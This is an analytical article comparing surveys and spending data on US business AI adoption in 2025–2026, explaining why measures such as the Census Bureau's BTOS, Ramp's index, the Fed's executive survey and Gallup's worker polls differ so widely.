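| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 | 3.7% | About 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | November 17, 2025 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any of its business functions | October 19, 2026 | 24.2% | 25.0% (latest) |

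The readings since November 2025 come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Kent Applied dates each reading by the end of the two weeks the question asks about, while the Bureau's article uses the end of the collection period, two weeks later. The Bureau's 19.8% for May 3, 2026, is therefore Kent Applied's figure for April 19. The latest reading, 25.0%, covers the two weeks ending November 1.

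Single readings can mislead because the panels differ. The rate fell from 18.9% in late January to 17.5% in early February, which looks like a setback. But the February reading came from the panel that had reported 17.3% in November, so those firms had in fact edged up. Averaging six readings in a row includes every panel once:

| Period | Average adoption rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2025 – January 25, 2026 | 17.9% | – |
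| January 26 – April 19 | 18.9% | +1.0 |
| April 20 – July 12 | 20.8% | +1.9 |
| July 13 – October 4 | 23.3% | +2.5 |

Growth has sped up over the year, from 1.0 to 2.5 points per 12 weeks. Each average rests on roughly 100,000 responses, so sampling error is too small to explain the increase. Businesses seem to have slightly underestimated their future use of AI. Between December and May, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, and about 21% to 25% were using it six months later.

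On September 29, 2026, the administration presented an order promoting the term "super intelligence" (SI), as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the Bureau had changed its questionnaire to comply, which produced the third wording. The question still explains that SI was formerly called AI, but the Bureau also replaced the list of examples with much more concrete ones, including generative tools for marketing, product design or coding, and virtual agents for customer service.

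The first reading with this wording was 24.2%, slightly below the previous 24.6%. It is fairer to compare each reading with the same panel's reading 12 weeks earlier, assuming the Bureau hadn't replaced its sample in between. On that basis, the first two readings rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points, close to the average rise of 2.5 points for the last six readings under the old term. So the change had no visible effect on the adoption rate, although IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported a rise in "do not know" answers. The unfamiliar term may have lost some yes answers while the clearer examples gained about as many.

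### What European firms report

Even the broader question may miss many firms that use AI. The St. Louis Fed compares the BTOS with a survey that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates in 32 countries. Firms in the Eurostat survey see a list of eight specific technologies, including machine learning, speech recognition, image recognition and language generation, and report whether they use any of them for any business purpose.

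Only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production processes, compared with 35% in marketing and sales, 31% in organizing business processes and 23% in accounting and controlling. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production.

In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in producing goods or services. If the European relationship held in the United States, about 34% would have used it for some purpose, roughly the rate in the Netherlands. On the new BTOS question, 17% of firms reported using AI, half that estimate.

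The 34% is also based on an early-2025 figure, while the 17% is from November. The St. Louis Fed's projection from the October rate of 10% is 45.4%, more than two and a half times the BTOS figure from a few weeks later. This projection is less reliable because only Austria and Sweden had production rates above 7%, so there is little or no European data near 10% to support it.

The St. Louis Fed considers two reasons for the remaining gap. One is that the European survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but leaving them out of the BTOS makes little difference. The other, more likely reason is that the European survey lists technologies. An office manager whose phone system transcribes calls may say no to a general question about AI but yes to "speech recognition" on a list. The BTOS's AI supplements, which ask in more detail, have also found higher rates.

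The BTOS's two-week period may also contribute, since a firm that last used AI a month ago could reasonably say yes to the European survey.

Part of the gap may also come from the multiplier. European firms report their AI use by purpose, so a firm that uses AI to answer customers can list it under marketing and sales. The old BTOS question had no such category, so some US firms probably counted this use as producing a service. The US production rate would then cover more uses than the European one, and multiplying it by five would give too high a figure.

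The comparison still gives some reason to think that the BTOS figures are too low. About 4% of EU firms used AI in production, and 21% of AI-using firms use it that way, which implies that about 19% of EU firms used AI. The first new BTOS readings were slightly below that, even though the St. Louis Fed finds that American workers are more likely than European workers to use AI on the job.

### Counting purchases instead of answers

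Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, measures AI adoption from its customers' spending rather than from a survey. Its AI Index is the share of businesses on its platform that paid for an AI product or service in a given month. Ramp identifies these payments from merchant names and the line items on receipts and bills. In September 2026 the index was 55.9%, compared with a BTOS rate of 23.8%.

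Kharazian had argued for nearly a year before the revision that the Census Bureau was undercounting AI use. He called the question's phrase "goods and services" confusing economists' language and said a software company might not know how to answer. He also thought the question ignored work such as finance, sales and customer service, where companies use AI heavily. The Bureau's interviews largely supported him.

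He was less accurate in writing that the official rate "refused to budge", because it more than doubled between September 2023 and September 2025. Changing the question also closed only around a fifth of the gap between the two measures. In September 2025 the index was at 43.8%, about 34 points above the BTOS. In November, with the new question in place, it was at 45.0%, about 28 points above.

Most of the remaining difference probably arises because Ramp counts only its own customers. Ramp (2025) called it a "fair criticism" that companies using its platform are more likely to adopt AI anyway, and Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) describes them as more "tech-forward" than typical US businesses. The same report says that more than half of US businesses pay for AI, but this is true only of businesses on Ramp. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?*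 (2026), which introduces Ramp's figures to the bank's public database, repeats the claim for "all businesses".

Differences in company size can't account for much. Ramp's small businesses alone had a rate of 50.0% in September, only 6 points below the overall index. Nor does the gap disappear within industries:

| Industry | Ramp, March 2026 | BTOS, collection ending May 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 50% | 20% |
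| Technology (information, in the BTOS) | 77% | 40% |
| Finance | 68% | 34% |
| Health care | 36% | 22% |
| Retail | 44% | About 14% |

The ratio is largest in retail, where Ramp's rate is about three times the Bureau's. Retailers that run their spending through Ramp are perhaps less typical of their industry than software companies on Ramp are of theirs.

If 23.8% of firms really used AI in September and Ramp's payments measured the same thing, the formula for a sample with too many AI users implies that AI users would have to be about four times as likely as other firms to be Ramp customers. That is a large difference, but a firm's interest in new software could plausibly lead it to use both AI and Ramp. The BTOS could also be skewed, because nine in ten firms don't reply. But for Ramp's rate to be the true national one, firms that use AI would have to be only a quarter as likely as others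 to answer a general survey about business conditions, which is harder to believe.

Ramp's measure also differs from the BTOS in what it detects. It misses free tools, employees' personal accounts and AI features built into other software. Kharazian says the index probably undercounts businesses that get Google's Gemini at no extra charge with their office software. But Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that a company can pay for a subscription its staff rarely use. One subscription is enough for a firm to count as an adopter, and Ramp's one-month window gives it more chances to qualify than the two weeks in the BTOS. Ramp puts median spending at $15.70 per employee per month among firms that pay for AI, and at $9,568 among the top 1%.

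The index is more useful for following purchases over time, but its sample is also changing, from just over 30,000 businesses in spring 2025 to more than 85,000 now. Its growth therefore combines new purchases by existing customers with the habits of customers who joined later. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the index rose by about 9 percentage points and the BTOS by 6, but the BTOS grew faster relative to its starting level, by 34% compared with 20% for the index. Ramp has since published a reading of 56.8%, apparently for October.

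## Counting firms or counting the people who work in them

The Census Bureau's headline rate counts each business once, so a two-person landscaping company affects it as much as a national supermarket chain. That is the right method for a question about businesses. But the largest 0.9% of private American firms employ most of the private-sector workforce, so weighting by employment gives those firms far more influence. The Atlanta Fed weights the SBU's 78% this way. The difference in weighting accounts for part of the 60-point gap between the SBU and the BTOS, though less than Allen suggests.

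### Two averages of the same answers

Let aᵢ be 1 if firm i uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, let eᵢ be its number of employees, and let N be the number of firms. Then

firm-weighted rate = Σaᵢ / N

employment-weighted rate = Σeᵢaᵢ / Σeᵢ

On the invented street with the ten-person bakery and four one-person shops, the first formula gives 1/5, or 20%, and the second gives 10/14, or 71%. Neither formula includes the number of people who use AI, so both rates would stay the same if everyone at the bakery except the owner gave up chatbots.

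Dividing the second formula by the first gives

employment-weighted rate / firm-weighted rate = average size of AI-using firms / average size of all firms

The bakery has 10 employees and the average firm on the street has 2.8, so the employment-weighted rate is about 3.6 times the unweighted rate. If firms that use AI were the same average size as other firms, the two rates would be equal.

Among US firms, this ratio was higher in 2018 than in 2024. McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Adoption in America* that fewer than 6% of firms used AI in 2018, but that these firms employed just over 18% of workers, so the average firm using AI was more than three times as large as the average firm. The corresponding rates in the BTOS for February 2024 were 5% and 9%, according to figures cited by Yotzov and colleagues, a ratio of about 1.8. The surveys asked different questions, but a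 fall in the ratio makes sense because using AI in 2018 often meant hiring specialists, whereas a small firm can now sign up for a chatbot in a few minutes.

### Use by firm size

The table combines the size distribution in Allen's note with BTOS rates that Willison averaged over the six readings up to October 4, 2026. The rate for the smallest group is the unweighted average of the rates for its four size classes.

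| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Multiplying each rate by the share of firms gives

0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23.1%

which is close to the 23.3% that the Bureau's national readings average over the same period. Using the shares of employment instead gives

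0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%

The largest firms contribute 0.4 points to the firm-weighted rate and 23 points to the employment-weighted rate. If all of them adopted AI, the first rate would rise by about half a point and the second by 33 points.

The headline BTOS rate therefore mostly reflects very small businesses, since about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. In October, 23.3% of these firms used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees and 22.1% of those with 10 to 19. Bonney and colleagues describe the pattern as J-shaped, with a slight dip after the smallest firms and then a long rise toward the largest.

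AI use has grown fastest in 2026 among the largest firms. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged around 30% in the first six readings under the new wording. In the spring, the U.S. Census Bureau put it at 37%, and at 32% for firms with 100 to 249 employees. The Bureau found that AI use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. The headline rate therefore understated how quickly AI was spreading in those months to the firms where most people work.

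But employment weighting makes the rate depend on relatively few responses. Firms with at least 250 employees supplied 2.2% of BTOS responses in late 2025, or about 440 in each round of 20,000, yet they carry more than half the weight. If 12% of those 440 firms use AI, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a simple random sample.

The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, published in November 2025, used an employment-weighted rate. It estimated from the old BTOS question that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest businesses. Even if each of the two rates is an average of six readings, sampling error among the largest firms alone gives the change a margin of error of about 1 point, so the fall could easily have been chance.

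The 11% is the share of workers employed by firms that used AI to produce goods or services, whether or not they used it themselves. In the same month, 41% of workers in the RPS and 46% of employees in Gallup's survey reported using AI.

### The Census Bureau's AI supplement

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added a supplement to the BTOS with more detailed questions on AI. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10% of those contacted. The sampling error is therefore tiny, but the low response rate could skew the results.

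Bonney and colleagues report two kinds of adoption, each weighted both ways:

| What the supplement counts | Share of firms | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% | 32% |
| Firms whose workers use AI in work-related tasks | 23% | 41% |

Both ratios are about 1.8, so firms that use AI in either sense have on average nearly twice as many employees as the typical firm.

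Differences between size classes can't fully explain the 32%. About 30% of firms with at least 250 employees, the class with the highest rate, used AI over those months, and an average across classes can't exceed that. The rest must come from differences within the top class, which includes both 300-person distributors and companies with hundreds of thousands of staff. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, Bonney and colleagues find rates of 50% to 60%, or 60% to 70% when weighted by employment.

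If about 20% of workers at smaller firms had an employer that used AI, the 32% implies that about 41% of workers at large firms did, compared with the 30% of large firms that used it. A similar adjustment would raise the 34% calculated above for October 2026 to a little over 40%.

More firms report AI use by their workers than report using AI in a business function. At least 5% of firms, employing at least 9% of workers, must therefore have staff who use AI for their tasks even though the firm reports no use in any function. A sales manager who rewrites her own emails with ChatGPT might be in this group. The reverse also happens, as when a dental practice has an automated phone assistant that takes bookings but nobody on the staff uses AI.

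Of the firms that use AI in a business function, 57% use it in three or fewer, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% report that it helps with writing or editing and 50% with searching for information.

Workers describing their own use give lower figures, particularly for writing. CBS News reported that in the Census Bureau's household survey, 32% of those who use AI on the job use it to write or draft text, and 37% use it to search for information or technical help. The questions differ, but a gap in this direction is expected, because one employee who drafts letters with a chatbot is enough to put the whole firm among the 85%.

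### More users than the firms can account for

The same arithmetic gives a test of the firm figures. Suppose uᵢ is the share of firm i's employees who use AI. The share of all workers who use it is then

Σeᵢuᵢ / Σeᵢ

The employment-weighted share of firms where workers use AI includes all of a firm's staff if anyone there uses it, while the share of workers who use AI includes only the fraction uᵢ who do. The first share should therefore be higher, unless at every firm either everyone uses AI or nobody does.

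The supplement's 41% fails this test because it equals the RPS rate of 41% and is below Gallup's total of 46%. The worker surveys' rates were higher in early 2026, at 43% and 50%.

Dividing a worker rate by an employment-weighted firm rate gives the share of staff at AI-using firms who would have to use AI for both rates to be correct. The table shows this calculation for the supplement's 41% and the SBU's 78%.

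| Worker rate, fall 2025 | Required share of staff if firms' rate is 41% | Required share if it is 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, total use: 46% | 112% | 59% |
| RPS, use for job: 40.7% | 99% | 52% |
| RPS, used last week: 35.2% | 86% | 45% |
| Gallup, frequent use: 26% | 63% | 33% |
| Gallup, daily use: 12% | 29% | 15% |

The first figure in the 41% column is impossible, the second is nearly impossible, and the others aren't much better. In technology, the industry where Gallup finds the most AI use, 77% of employees are total users, 57% are frequent users and 31% are daily users. For the 41% column to be right, the average AI-using firm in the whole economy would have to exceed the first two rates and nearly match the third. The 78% column is much more believable, since its figures are slightly below Gallup's rates for professional services (62%, 36% and 16%).

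Differences in coverage don't reconcile the 41% with the worker surveys. The BTOS leaves out government employers, while both worker surveys include government workers. If those workers used AI far more than others, they could raise the worker rates without affecting the firm rate. But Gallup's total for government was in the low 40s, close to the national figure. Government accounts for roughly 15% of employees, so if its rate is 42%, excluding it would raise Gallup's total from 46% to about 47%. Public schools and universities probably push the true government rate up, since Gallup finds more AI use in education, but even at 50%, excluding government would lower the 46% total by less than a point. The BTOS also omits self-employed people with no staff. The RPS includes them, but Gallup, which covers only people who work for an organization, has the higher total.

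Differences in reference periods explain a little more, since Gallup's total includes people who last used AI months ago. But they don't help explain the RPS's 35.2%, because anyone who used AI last week also used it in the last two weeks. That figure still requires 86% of staff to be users. According to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, the supplement asked about business functions over two weeks and about AI's effects on tasks over six months. If its question on workers' use also covered six months, the 41% should be higher still.

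The worker surveys could be too high. The RPS panel may contain too many AI enthusiasts, but Gallup recruits its panel at random, and its total would have to be far too high to fit a firm rate of 41%. If an average of 60% of the staff at AI-using firms used AI, a generous assumption, only about 25% of all workers would use it, little more than half of what Gallup finds.

That leaves AI use that firms don't report. In large firms it must be very common. If each employee had only a 2% chance of using AI, independently of the others, a firm of 250 would have at least one user with a probability of

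1 − 0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Actual AI use is much higher than 2% in every industry Gallup tracks. Use is concentrated in some firms, because some employers ban AI and AI is of little use in some kinds of work, but the concentration would have to be extreme for most large firms to have no users. Yet only about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in October 2026.

Many of the rest presumably answered correctly as they understood the question. Someone answering for a trucking company may know that the dispatchers use ChatGPT and still not think that "this business" uses AI in its business functions. That reading is less plausible for the question about workers' tasks, where the shortfall probably has more to do with what respondents know about their colleagues.

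The BTOS may therefore be reasonably accurate in counting firms that have deliberately adopted AI, but it greatly undercounts firms where somebody uses it.

### The executives' 78 percent

The SBU counts a firm as a user if its executive says the business "currently" uses any of the seven listed technologies. The list is narrower in practice than it looks, because few firms use robotics or autonomous vehicles. Across the four countries where Yotzov and colleagues arranged for firms to be asked the same question, 9% used robotics and 3% used autonomous vehicles, compared with 41% for text generation and around 30% each for visual content and for data processing with machine learning.

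The US results depend on the weighting, but only moderately:

| SBU, November 2025 | Weighted by employment | Each responding firm counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed AI technology | 78% | 69.4% |
| Text generation with large language models | 54% | 46.4% |

The second column still isn't a rate for American firms in general, because the sample contains so many large ones. Firms with at least 250 employees made up 27.4% of the responses, about 30 times their share of all firms. The sample also excludes most American businesses, because the SBU and its foreign counterparts draw their panels from firms with ten or more employees, according to slides that Yotzov and colleagues presented in June 2026.

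Summaries of the study often leave out the employment weighting. NBER's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, gives 78% as the rate for US businesses, as does the paper's own text. The employment weights appear only in the notes to the paper's charts. The 69% in the paper's abstract is an average over the four countries, weighted by employment for all but Australia, and is easily confused with the unweighted US figure of 69.4%.

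Allen calls the SBU a good upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work. This makes sense for tools that employers provide, since a firm with one AI system in its accounts department counts in full. But many workers have a chatbot on their phones, so the SBU isn't an upper bound on the share who could use AI.

Allen also notes that the SBU's 54% for language models isn't far above the RPS's 41% for generative AI, and thinks much of the difference comes from the weighting. But the two figures seem suspiciously close. For both to be correct, about 75% of the staff at firms that use language models would have to use generative AI for their jobs, which is almost as high as Gallup's total for technology. The 54% leaves out firms that use generative AI only for images, and executives probably also miss some of the text generation in their firms.

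### How much of the gap is weighting

In an April 2026 note, Allen says he believes that the surveys' different samples, combined with higher adoption at large firms, probably explain a considerable share of the gap between the BTOS and the SBU. In May, Bonney and colleagues published the supplement's employment-weighted rate, which allows a direct check of this explanation.

Weighting the BTOS by employment raises its AI adoption rate from 18% to 32%. This accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the BTOS and the SBU, or a bit less than a quarter. Weighting can't explain the other 46 points, because they remain when both rates are employment-weighted and cover private firms in the same months.

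The check can also start from the SBU. Suppose its adoption rate is s at firms with fewer than 250 employees and l at larger ones, and that the employment weights match the national distribution. The two published rates then give two equations:

0.726s + 0.274l = 69.4

0.439s + 0.561l = 78

The solution is about 61% for the smaller firms and 91% for the larger ones. More than 99% of American firms are in the smaller group, so an SBU rate that counted each firm once would also be about 61%. Changing the weights removes 17 of the 60 points, close to the 14 found from the other direction.

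The two-group split is crude, and the result would be much lower if adoption were far weaker at the smallest firms. But Allen finds that SBU rates are similar at firms with 1 to 49 and 50 to 99 employees, the two smallest size groups. His rates for language models are similar in every group except the largest, as the equations assume. The equations give about 39% for firms with fewer than 250 employees and 66% for larger ones. With each firm counted once, the estimated rate for language models alone is still more than twice the BTOS rate for AI of any kind.

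The absence of very small firms from the SBU panel also explains little of the difference between the two surveys. In the October BTOS figures, firms with 10 to 19 employees were slightly less likely to use AI than the average firm, so dropping all firms with fewer than ten employees would hardly change the BTOS rate.

Around 30% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in the BTOS in late 2025, compared with roughly 91% calculated from the SBU. This is the clearest evidence that something other than firm size must explain the gap, since both figures cover firms of broadly the same size.

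The SBU's list of technologies probably explains much of the difference. As with the European survey's list, specific names may prompt executives to report AI they would otherwise overlook. "Currently use" is also a looser criterion than use in the last two weeks, and the surveys' respondents differ in what they know and in how much they may want to report AI use.

The SBU panel might contain firms that are unusually keen to adopt AI. Yotzov and colleagues defend its quality by showing that its sales and employment growth track the national figures over ten years. But they first adjusted the survey data to have the same mean and variance as the official series, so their charts show only that growth in the panel rises and falls at about the same times as national growth. The charts can't show whether the firms' average growth is typical, and they don't cover AI use.

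### Other surveys of executives

Adoption in two other surveys is closer to the SBU's level than to the Census Bureau's. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two-thirds of 313 Texas executives reported in May that their firm was using AI. The share was the same as in December 2025 and up from 59% a year earlier. With 313 responses, the margin of error is about 5 points, so adoption could have grown steadily between December and May even though the reported share didn't change.

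For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. More than half of the firms had invested in AI during 2025, and more than 40% had not. Among small firms, fewer than half had invested. Investment is a stricter test than use, because staff can use free chatbots without the firm spending anything.

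The median firm in that survey had 118 employees. In the BTOS, only about 30% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in the same months. A larger share of firms told Baslandze and colleagues that they had paid for AI, even though these firms were typically smaller. The SBU's list of technologies is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference. However, the two executive surveys aren't fully independent, since the Atlanta Fed helps run both. Finance chiefs who volunteer for a panel may also work at better-managed firms.

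The SBU's AI questions now run twice a year. The second round took place between May and July 2026 and added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's November update reports that, of the seven countries, the US still had the highest adoption among firms, and Mexico and South Africa had the lowest. Executives expect only modest growth over the next three years, with a net 4% of firms expecting to start using AI.

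In the new round, firms in most countries, led by those in the US, the UK and Germany, forecast that they will use less generative AI in three years than they do now, but more of every other kind. The wording of the question may explain this better than a real decline would, since worker surveys show chatbot use still rising. The British version asks executives which technologies they currently use and then which they "intend to make use of" over the next three years. Someone whose firm already uses a language model could easily read the second part as asking what the firm plans to add, and leave the generative AI box empty.

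## Whether employees, managers or executives answer

Gallup asks employees about their own AI use and whether their organization has integrated AI to improve productivity, efficiency and quality. Kemp reports that in the fall of 2025, 38% said their organization had, 41% said it hadn't and 21% didn't know. By August 2026, 49% said it had.

Gallup correctly describes the August result as a share of employees, but then restates it as "49% of U.S. organizations". The result doesn't measure the share of organizations, because a company with 10,000 employees is far more likely to turn up in the sample than one with ten. Colleagues at the same company can also disagree about whether it has integrated AI.

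Gallup's figure is more comparable to the SBU's 78%, which also measures the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Even if everyone who answered "don't know" in the fall worked for an employer that used AI, Gallup's figure would reach only 59%. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from Gallup's word "integrated", which suggests an official rollout, while the SBU counts any current use of a listed technology.

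### Why the series breaks in 2025

Until mid-2025, Gallup let employees answer only yes or no. Kemp reports that the yes share rose from 33% in May 2024 to 44% in May 2025. Gallup then added "don't know", and in August 2025 the answers were 37% yes, 40% no and 23% don't know. A chart that joins the two versions of the question therefore appears to show some employers abandoning AI in a quarter when employees' own use rose by 5 points.

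The change also suggests that most unsure people had been guessing no. The yes share fell by 7 points and the no share by 16, so if nothing else changed, about 30% of the people who moved to "don't know" would otherwise have said yes. If integration had instead kept growing at the previous year's pace, the old question would have found about 47% yes in August, and that 30% would be about 42%.

In the new series, the share answering yes rose by 12 points in the year to August 2026. Half of that rise came in a single quarter, when the share went from 41% to 47%. Kemp argues that this was real adoption rather than growing awareness, because the share who didn't know stayed at about one in five. That is plausible, but growing awareness could also raise the yes share without changing the "don't know" share, if employees who had wrongly answered no learned of tools their companies already had.

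### Use by rank

More senior employees are more likely to know whether their employer has integrated AI and to use it themselves. The top group in Gallup's results, "leaders", consists of managers of managers.

| | Total use, fall 2025 | Frequent use, fall 2025 | Frequent use, Q2 2023 | Don't know if employer has integrated AI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 69% | 44% | 17% | 7% |
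| Managers | 55% | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| Individual contributors | 40% | 23% | 9% | 26% |
| All employees | 46% | 26% | 11% | 23% |

A survey of leaders alone would have overstated the whole workforce's total use by 23 percentage points. Kemp says the gap between leaders and other employees has widened since 2023, which is true in percentage points. But leaders were about 1.9 times as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users in both 2023 and 2025.

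Kemp also attributes part of the gap to the kind of work leaders do. Total use was 66% in remote-capable jobs and 32% in others. If every leader had a remote-capable job, their type of work would predict a rate of 66%, only 3 points below the 69% they reported. If 80% of them did, it would predict 59%, and the other 10 points would have to come from something else, such as better access to tools or pressure to set an example.

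### How much executives use AI

The SBU asks executives how much they personally use AI in a typical working week, and they choose from four bands. To get an average, Yotzov and colleagues count "up to 1 hour" as half an hour, "1 to 5 hours" as three hours and "more than 5 hours" as seven and a half. The US average for November 2025 is 1.7 hours a week.

That average and Allen's shares for the first two of those bands (35% and 29%) imply that about 9% of executives used AI for more than five hours and about 27% didn't use it at all. The average depends heavily on the value assigned to the top band. If executives in that band actually averaged 15 hours, the overall average would be about 2.4 hours.

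Executives averaged 1.7 hours of AI use, and US employees averaged around 1.8 hours when Yotzov and colleagues asked them about generative AI in the December 2025 SWAA. Since 73% of executives use AI, their average works out to about 2.3 hours per user. If 35% to 41% of employees were users, as in the RPS that November, their average works out to between four and a half and five hours per user. So executives are more likely to use AI, but those who do seem to spend about half as much time on it as employees who use it.

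The executives' question covered any kind of AI in a typical week, while the employees' question covered generative AI in the previous week. The broader definition should have raised the executives' hours, so it doesn't explain why they reported fewer hours than employees.

Yotzov and colleagues treat executives' personal use of AI as a useful proxy for wider adoption, partly because executives can tell their staff to use it. It looks like a poor proxy, because it would overstate how many workers use AI and understate how much time those users spend with it.

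### What each respondent can see

Suppose a furniture maker with 300 employees has a camera system that uses AI to find flaws in boards. Its finance chief approved the purchase. A sales representative uses a free chatbot to rewrite quotes. The accounts assistant who fills in the company's government surveys doesn't know about the camera system or the chatbot.

The three would give different but honest answers. The finance chief would tell the SBU that the firm uses AI, without knowing about the chatbot. The sales representative would tell Gallup that she uses AI in her role, but might say that her employer hasn't integrated it. The accounts assistant would answer the BTOS with "no" or "do not know".

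Researchers disagree about how often someone like an accounts assistant answers the BTOS. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that BTOS respondents are typically not executives and so may not be informed about AI use. The March revision omits this remark. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag responds to the criticism by citing Bonney and colleagues, who compared BTOS respondents ranging from owners and top executives to administrative staff. He says their results suggest that the respondent's position could account for only a modest difference in overall use rates.

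Goldschlag adds that someone in charge is more likely to fill in the form at a smaller firm. This argument is strong for the BTOS headline rate, because most American firms have fewer than five employees, and the owner of a four-person business presumably knows whether it uses AI. The argument is weaker for large companies, which dominate any employment-weighted rate. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Yotzov and colleagues include the economists behind the SBU, and Goldschlag co-wrote an earlier Census Bureau study of AI in the BTOS.

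Allen finds that "do not know" answers made up 10% to 11% of BTOS responses at the end of 2025, and cites earlier Census Bureau research in which most respondents who lacked the knowledge chose that answer. If all the firms that answered "do not know" used AI, the BTOS rate would rise from 18% to about 29%, still 49 points below the SBU's. This upper limit doesn't account for respondents who confidently but wrongly answer no.

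### Use that the employer doesn't see

Allen also considers "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without the knowledge or approval of management or the IT department. Surveys by the Conference Board in 2023 and by Microsoft and LinkedIn in 2024 found a fair amount of it. Allen doubts that it is still a major cause of the gaps between surveys, because executives in the SBU now report high adoption. The SBU rate would be low if managers were largely unaware of AI in their firms.

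That argument works well for the SBU. Because 78% of firms already say yes, hidden use could add at most 22 points. The argument applies much less to the BTOS, where most firms answer no.

Like Gallup and the RPS, the Census Bureau's own household survey suggests that the BTOS misses a lot of AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Of those users, 24% had used it every day in the previous week, 46% on some days and 30% not at all. That means about 13% of all workers used AI daily and 38% or 39% used it at least once that week. The daily figure equals Gallup's for early 2026, and the weekly figure is close to the RPS's 39.2% for the second quarter.

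(The Bureau gives its results for individual tasks as shares of all workers, not of AI users as in the CBS News account. The 32% who write with AI are therefore about 58% of users.)

The household survey gives the same four examples of AI as the BTOS did at the time. Yet in the BTOS supplement, firms employing only 41% of workers reported that any of their employees used AI for work tasks. The supplement's form, which Goldschlag reproduces, covers the last six months and gives writing emails as an example, so it should have caught even light use. For both surveys to be right, about 94% of the staff at those firms must have used AI in a single week.

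The household survey includes government employees, and its list of tasks may have helped workers remember using AI, but neither difference seems large enough to make that 94% believable. The person answering for a firm may often not know what colleagues do at their desks, even if no one is being secretive. An employee can use a chatbot openly, with her manager's approval, without that person hearing of it.

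Gallup's two questions give a minimum for the share of employees who use AI outside official programs. In the fall of 2025, 46% of employees used AI and 38% said their employer had integrated it, so at least 8% used it without saying their employer had. By August 2026, that minimum had fallen to 4%. The true share could be much higher, because many employees who said their employer had integrated AI don't use it themselves.

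In August 2026, 49% of employees said their employer had integrated AI, but only 32% used AI at least a few times a week. So at least 17% of employees said their employer had integrated AI but used it less often than that or never.

### Pressure to overstate or conceal

Survey respondents sometimes give the answer that makes them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. Allen suggests that the direction of this bias may have changed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, employers worried about security, so firms and employees may have understated their use. Senior leaders may now feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure, which would raise the SBU's rate.

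The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Allen points to the different expectations that Yotzov and colleagues found. Over the next three years, US executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.3% and cut employment by 1.2%, while employees expected it to raise productivity by 0.9% and employment by 0.5%. But executives could be more optimistic about productivity because they know more about their firms' plans, or because they are wrong. Neither explanation would mean that they exaggerate current use.

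Some of the executives' other answers are evidence against exaggeration. About 91% of US firms in the SBU reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on employment. Employees were more positive than executives about AI's past effects. Most executives also reported using AI for less than an hour a week, which someone trying to look advanced would be unlikely to admit. Executives may still feel pressure to say that their firm has adopted AI, but not to claim that it has worked.

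Concealment by employees is just as hard to measure with a survey, because someone who hides AI use from her boss may also hide it from a pollster. Software usage records avoid this problem. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses ChatGPT's records to compare use across job functions, seniority levels and managerial positions within established firms. These records can show who uses ChatGPT most at those firms, but not how many American workers use AI. Comparing people's survey answers with their own usage records would directly test for exaggeration.

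### Proposals for federal surveys

In spring 2026, nine senators from both parties urged the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Labor Department and the Census Bureau to collect better data on AI and jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) responds with draft questions for the CPS, which covers about 60,000 households a month. Three of them would run every month:

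- whether the person used generative AI for work-related tasks in the past month
- how often, from "daily" to "once or less"
- whether the employer provides AI tools or paid subscriptions, with "don't know" as an option

Unlike Gallup's question and the RPS's main question, these questions include both a reference period and a frequency scale. But the third question would go only to people who use AI, so it would miss workers who don't use the AI tools their employer pays for.

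A proposed annual supplement would fix that by asking every employed person. It would also ask about the employer's stance on AI, with answers ranging from "required or expected" to "formally prohibited". Combined with the questions on use, this would give a national estimate of how many people admit to using AI against their employer's rules. In the CPS, however, one person usually answers for the whole household and may not know whether the others use AI at work.

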